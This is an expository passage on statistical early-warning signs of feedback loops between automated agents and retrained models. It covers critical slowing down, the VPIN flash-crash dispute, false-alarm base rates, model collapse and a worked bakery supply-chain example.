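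The choice of smoothing can create a false signal or hide a real one. Suppose a price's random fluctuations are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of 1, while inflation raises the price steadily by 6 over the window. If the monitor doesn't remove the trend, the autocorrelation comes out at about 0.75. If it subtracts a curve that follows the data too closely, it also removes the slow fluctuations it was meant to find. Dakos and colleagues varied the window and the smoothing for their three longest series, and the rise mostly held up. They also note that they could have found more significant trends by tailoring the settings to each series. An operator who wants to trust an alarm should therefore fix the settings before looking at the data.

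### Missing warnings and false ones

Slowing down gives a warning only if the system approaches its threshold gradually. Dakos and colleagues say that a sudden large disturbance will come without warning. This limit matters a great deal for AI agents because software changes in jumps. If an update raises the cross-effects in the two-agent matrix from zero to 0.6 overnight, the largest eigenvalue jumps from 0.5 to 1.1, with no intermediate values for a monitor to measure. A new agent joining a market can have the same effect. Slowing is a more plausible warning where influence builds gradually, as when customers adopt an agent over several months.

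Other changes can look like slowing. If the variance of the outside noise doubles, the output's variance doubles too, even though *a* is unchanged. Persistent outside shocks are harder to recognise. Suppose an agent with no partner keeps half of its own deviation each round, and demand, which used to be independent between rounds, develops an autocorrelation of 0.8. The autocorrelation of the agent's output rises from 0.5 to 0.93, higher than the 0.87 in the real loop above. Passive monitoring can't distinguish this case from a real loop, but the operator can by adding a random push, which would still fade by half each round.

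Testing warning signs only on systems that collapsed can also bias the results. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor’s Fallacy*, simulated animal populations under constant conditions. Nothing was pushing the populations towards a threshold, but 266 of them died out by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in populations picked at random. Populations are pulled back towards their normal size, so those that cross the threshold usually do so in a quick run of steps in one direction, which looks like strong autocorrelation. A stricter method, which fits a model of a system nearing a threshold, raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, but Boettiger and Hastings caution that this doesn't make it immune to them.

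The ecologist John Drake suggested that this pattern might still help forecast chance collapses. In reply, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) showed in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* that the pattern precedes any large deviation, even in a model with a single stable state and no other state to collapse into. They also point out that harmless, smooth transitions can produce rising variance and autocorrelation.

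Investigators of AI incidents risk the same bias, because they usually start from something that went wrong. If they take ten market crashes from an incident database and find that autocorrelation rose before seven of them, they still need to know how often it rose in comparable weeks without a crash.

Experiments avoid the problem by choosing the system before anyone knows the outcome. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment on a whole lake, in which researchers gradually added predatory fish over three years to destabilise the food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that slowing occurs outside models, but the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, so the time left to prevent the change may have been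 shorter than the time left before it finished. Real warnings can also go unnoticed. Boettiger (2012) mentions work in which detection failed at commonly observed levels of noise.

### The dispute over VPIN

The best-known claim that a statistic could have warned of a crash among trading programs concerns the 2010 flash crash. *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) presented VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, which measures how one-sided trading has become. The method divides trading into buckets of equal volume, estimates how much of each came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers, and averages the imbalance over recent buckets. A bucket of 40,000 contracts, with 28,000 attributed to eager buyers and 12,000 to eager sellers, has an imbalance of 0.4. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN rose in the hours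 and days before the crash and reached the highest level in the contract's history by 2:30 pm, two minutes before the plunge began.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from records of every trade in the same futures contract. They agreed that it was high before the crash, but found that it had been higher on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or 4.3% of trading days in that period. It reached its record high only after the crash had subsided.

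Andersen and Bondarenko also argued that VPIN partly measures how busy the market is. The original version treats all the trades in one minute as purchases if the price rose and as sales if it fell. Suppose these directions are as random as coin tosses. At 1,000 contracts a minute, a bucket of 40,000 contracts combines 40 tosses, which mostly cancel out, and the average imbalance is 0.125. At 10,000 contracts a minute, it combines only four, and the average is 0.375. VPIN would triple even though trading was no more one-sided. When they replaced the one-minute periods with blocks of equal volume, the measure's correlation with volatility became negative.

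Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) rejected the criticism in a comment also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, writing that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and conclusions the three had never drawn. By then they had a newer version of VPIN, which estimates buying and selling from the size of price changes. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), they present it as a useful indicator of short-term volatility. In their published rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), they add that independent research refutes the critics.

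*Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) reports that the rejoinder also dismisses isolated earlier peaks as irrelevant, because VPIN stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the original version stayed above only the 95.3rd percentile in the last hour, and that it had been that high for at least an hour on 39 earlier days. The newer version did worse, with 131 such days. The VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect, gave a stronger warning when compared with its own average over the previous month. At 2 pm, this simple measure was near its 99th percentile, while the newer VPIN was near its 80th.

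The independent research came mainly from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Testing VPIN on Big Data* (Wu, Bethel and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on 94 futures contracts over 66 months. The team tried 16,000 combinations of settings and reduced the average false-positive rate to 7%. For a VPIN alarm to count as correct, volatility afterwards only had to be above average. Volatility tends to persist, so Andersen and Bondarenko tried using current volatility as the alarm. When it was above its 95th percentile, later volatility was above average every time. The Berkeley team objected that this perfect score came from dividing zero by zero because there were no alarms to count. That is hard to accept, since about 5% of days lie above the 95th percentile by definition. Their other objection is stronger. Counting a run of high readings as one event gives fewer than 20 events per contract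 over the whole period at the strictest threshold, so VPIN raises alarms less constantly than the critics first implied.

Andersen and Bondarenko have the better evidence on whether VPIN reached a historic high before the crash. Their later *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* used more accurate records of who bought and who sold, and concluded that VPIN forecasts volatility only because rising volatility affects the measure. A defender could answer that an alarm may correctly identify a fragile market that happens not to crash, but this makes the alarm almost impossible to refute unless someone defines fragility in advance and measures it in another way. Anyone who proposes a warning sign for feedback loops should show that it does better than a simple measure such as today's volatility.

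Slower recovery from small disturbances might not have given much warning of the flash crash either. The program that sold a fixed share of recent volume started at 2:32 pm, and the loop through its own sales didn't exist until then.

### Why most alarms are false

An alarm set at VPIN's level just before the flash crash would have sounded on 27 days, but a flash crash followed on only one of them. Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 pairs of agents, and 1% of them form loops. The test detects 80% of the loops and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 loops and 495 of the 9,900 harmless pairs, so only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are true.

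The phrase "false-positive rate" can hide how many alarms are false. The Berkeley team's 7% is the share of *alarms* that were false, whereas the 5% here is the share of *harmless pairs* that set off an alarm, and it leaves 86% of alarms false. If the same test is meant to find only loops that are close to amplifying, and only one loop in ten is, fewer than 2% of alarms are true. With monthly checks, a harmless pair that has an independent 5% risk each time has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

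A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, a second alarm multiplies the odds of a loop by 80/5, or 16, and raises the share of true alarms from 14% to 72%. The second test also misses a fifth of the loops the first one flagged, leaving 64 of the original 100. Variance and autocorrelation from the same log are a poor combination because a slow change in demand can raise both. An operator would do better to screen all pairs of systems with the log statistics, which take less effort, then run the noise test only on the flagged pairs, because its random numbers are unrelated to demand.

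### Rare cases go first

When models retrain on one another's output, there are too few rounds to compute a rolling autocorrelation, so a monitor has to check what each new version can still do. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis on model collapse, summarises experiments in which models lost rare patterns first, while their average performance seemed stable.

Suppose a model's outputs follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation shrinks by 10% over several generations. The share of outputs within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to 73%, a change few users would notice. The share more than three away falls from 0.27% to 0.09%, so two thirds of the extreme cases have gone. Ott proves that when each model fits such a curve to the previous model's samples, collapse is practically certain unless the amount of data grows fast enough or developers keep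 the old data. With 100 samples per generation, the standard deviation would shrink by 10% in about 21 generations in a typical run. The mathematics covers only simple cases like this one, so these numbers can't give a timetable for language models.

An ordinary benchmark would not detect the loss of rare cases. If 1% of its questions concern rare cases and accuracy on those falls from 80% to 40%, the overall score falls by 0.4 percentage points. That is less than the standard error, which is about 0.7 points on a test of 2,000 questions with a score near 90%. A separate set of 200 rare questions would clearly show the same fall. The developer has to write these questions from sources that no model has influenced, and keep them out of the training data. Even then, a loss of rare cases doesn't prove that there is a loop, because a smaller model, a stricter content filter or a setting that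 makes outputs less random could have the same effect.

### Converging outputs

In the two-agent matrix, the agents' outputs become more correlated as the cross-effects between them grow. With independent noise, the correlation is 0 when the cross-effects are 0, 0.28 when they are 0.2, and 0.82 when they are 0.45. Dakos describes a similar tendency in physics and ecology, where linked units often become more correlated before a shift.

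Shared training data or a shared news source can produce the same correlation. If two unlinked agents receive noise with a correlation of 0.82, their outputs are equally correlated. But each agent's autocorrelation stays at 0.5 and its variance at 1.3, while in the loop they rise to 0.87 and 5.6. The higher autocorrelation reflects slower recovery from disturbances. Convergence with slower recovery is therefore better evidence of a loop than convergence alone, unless the shared influence itself changes slowly.

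For language models, a single figure such as Kim and co-workers' 60% agreement on wrong answers can't show whether the agreement comes from common training data or from a loop. Common data would produce high agreement from the start, whereas a loop should increase it each time one model trains on the other's output. Investigators therefore need successive versions of both models, A and B, and a comparison model that trained on the same public sources but not on the suspected partner's text. If agreement between A and B rises from 60% to 66% over two versions, and agreement between A and the comparison model rises from 60% to 65%, the link between A and B can explain only one percentage point of the rise. In practice, the comparison model would have to be small, because nobody will retrain a frontier model for this.

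Unusual errors that two systems share are more informative than their average agreement. If a mistake occurs only in A's private data, then appears in A's answers and later in B's, the two systems are unlikely to have picked it up from shared public data. As with watermarks, showing a loop also requires finding a trace of B in a later version of A.

### A shrinking share of fresh data

Critical slowing down appears as the share of fresh data falls, because the model recovers more slowly from old errors. When a model mixes a share p of fresh data with its own earlier output, as in Wu, Zhou and Su's equations, an old error shrinks to 1 − p of its size each round, so 1 − p takes the place of a. Fresh shares of 50%, 10% and 5% match the first three rows of the table on recovery.

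On this measure, the web is still far from the threshold. By Visokay and colleagues' estimate, a developer training on an unfiltered crawl would have a fresh share of roughly 76%, which puts *a* near 0.24. If the share of AI text kept rising by about 8 points a year, *a* would pass 0.5 in a little over three years. This calculation is crude because it treats all AI text as coming from one model and every human page as fresh, even if its writer copied a chatbot's claim.

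The fresh share for subjects with few sources also matters more than the average. If 19 of the 20 pages about an obscure product are machine-written, the fresh share for that product is 5% and a is 0.95. A developer could track the fresh share by subject and look first at subjects with few sources. Because a can't exceed 1 in these models, a falling fresh share is a warning of errors that accumulate and fade slowly. Runaway growth needs another mechanism, such as users or rankings that favour the error.

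### Ordering the evidence

Each of these signs is a reason to investigate. To establish that a loop is close to amplifying, investigators must show that a path exists, that material travels along it, that a perturbation returns, and that the estimated gain is rising towards 1. Each finding is harder to obtain than the one before and rules out more of the innocent explanations.

The flour loop, which runs from the bakery's orders to the wholesaler's price, the forecaster's shortage index and back, had a gain of 1.2 when the bakery ordered 1% more flour for each 1% rise in the index. Suppose instead that the bakery orders 0.5% more for each 1% rise during the first 100 days, 0.625% more during the next 100 and 0.75% more during the 100 after that. The loop gain rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and then 0.90. Nobody has calculated the gain yet, but the bakery notices that the autocorrelation of its daily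 orders has risen from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A path exists | Documents show that each agent reads the previous one's output | The index uses only weather and harvest data |
| Material travels along it | Joined logs link an order to a price change and then to an index update | The wholesaler fixed its price before the order arrived |
| A perturbation returns | Random changes in the bakery's orders affect its later orders | The effect is close to zero in a sufficiently sensitive test |
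| The gain is rising towards 1 | Repeated tests give 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 | Repeated tests stay near 0.60 |

A missing path rules out only the loop that the investigators had in mind. If the forecaster doesn't use the wholesaler's price, a trade newspaper might still report that price and influence the bakery in another way. A single order logged after the price change it supposedly caused proves little, but if prices regularly changed before the orders, the explanation fails.

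The bakery tests for a returning perturbation by adding a random change, with a standard deviation of 2%, to each day's order. If unexplained daily variation is also 2%, 100 days of data give the estimated gain a standard error of about 0.1. A gain of 0.60 would be easy to detect, and an estimate of zero would rule out anything much above 0.2. The bakery must also run a copy of its agent with the index frozen, to check that the agent isn't simply basing today's order on yesterday's. If the copy's orders still follow the random changes, the effect doesn't need to pass through the other two companies.

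The rise in the gain is the hardest part to prove. If the bakery ran this test in each of the three periods, the increase from 0.60 to 0.90 would be only about twice its standard error of 0.14. A rise in the autocorrelation of orders while the gain stayed near 0.60 would probably come from something outside the loop, such as a long drought that kept the index high. If the estimates do rise as in the table, a straight line through them predicts a gain of 1.05 for the next period, with a standard error of about 0.15, so the chance that the gain will pass 1 is only slightly better than even.

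Waiting for a firmer answer would take another 100 days, by which time the loop might already be amplifying. The bakery can instead return its agent to the original setting of 0.5%. If a loop caused the slow recovery, the gain will fall back to 0.60 and the autocorrelation of orders should follow within weeks. If a drought caused it, the bakery's orders will respond less strongly to the index but will be as persistent as before.
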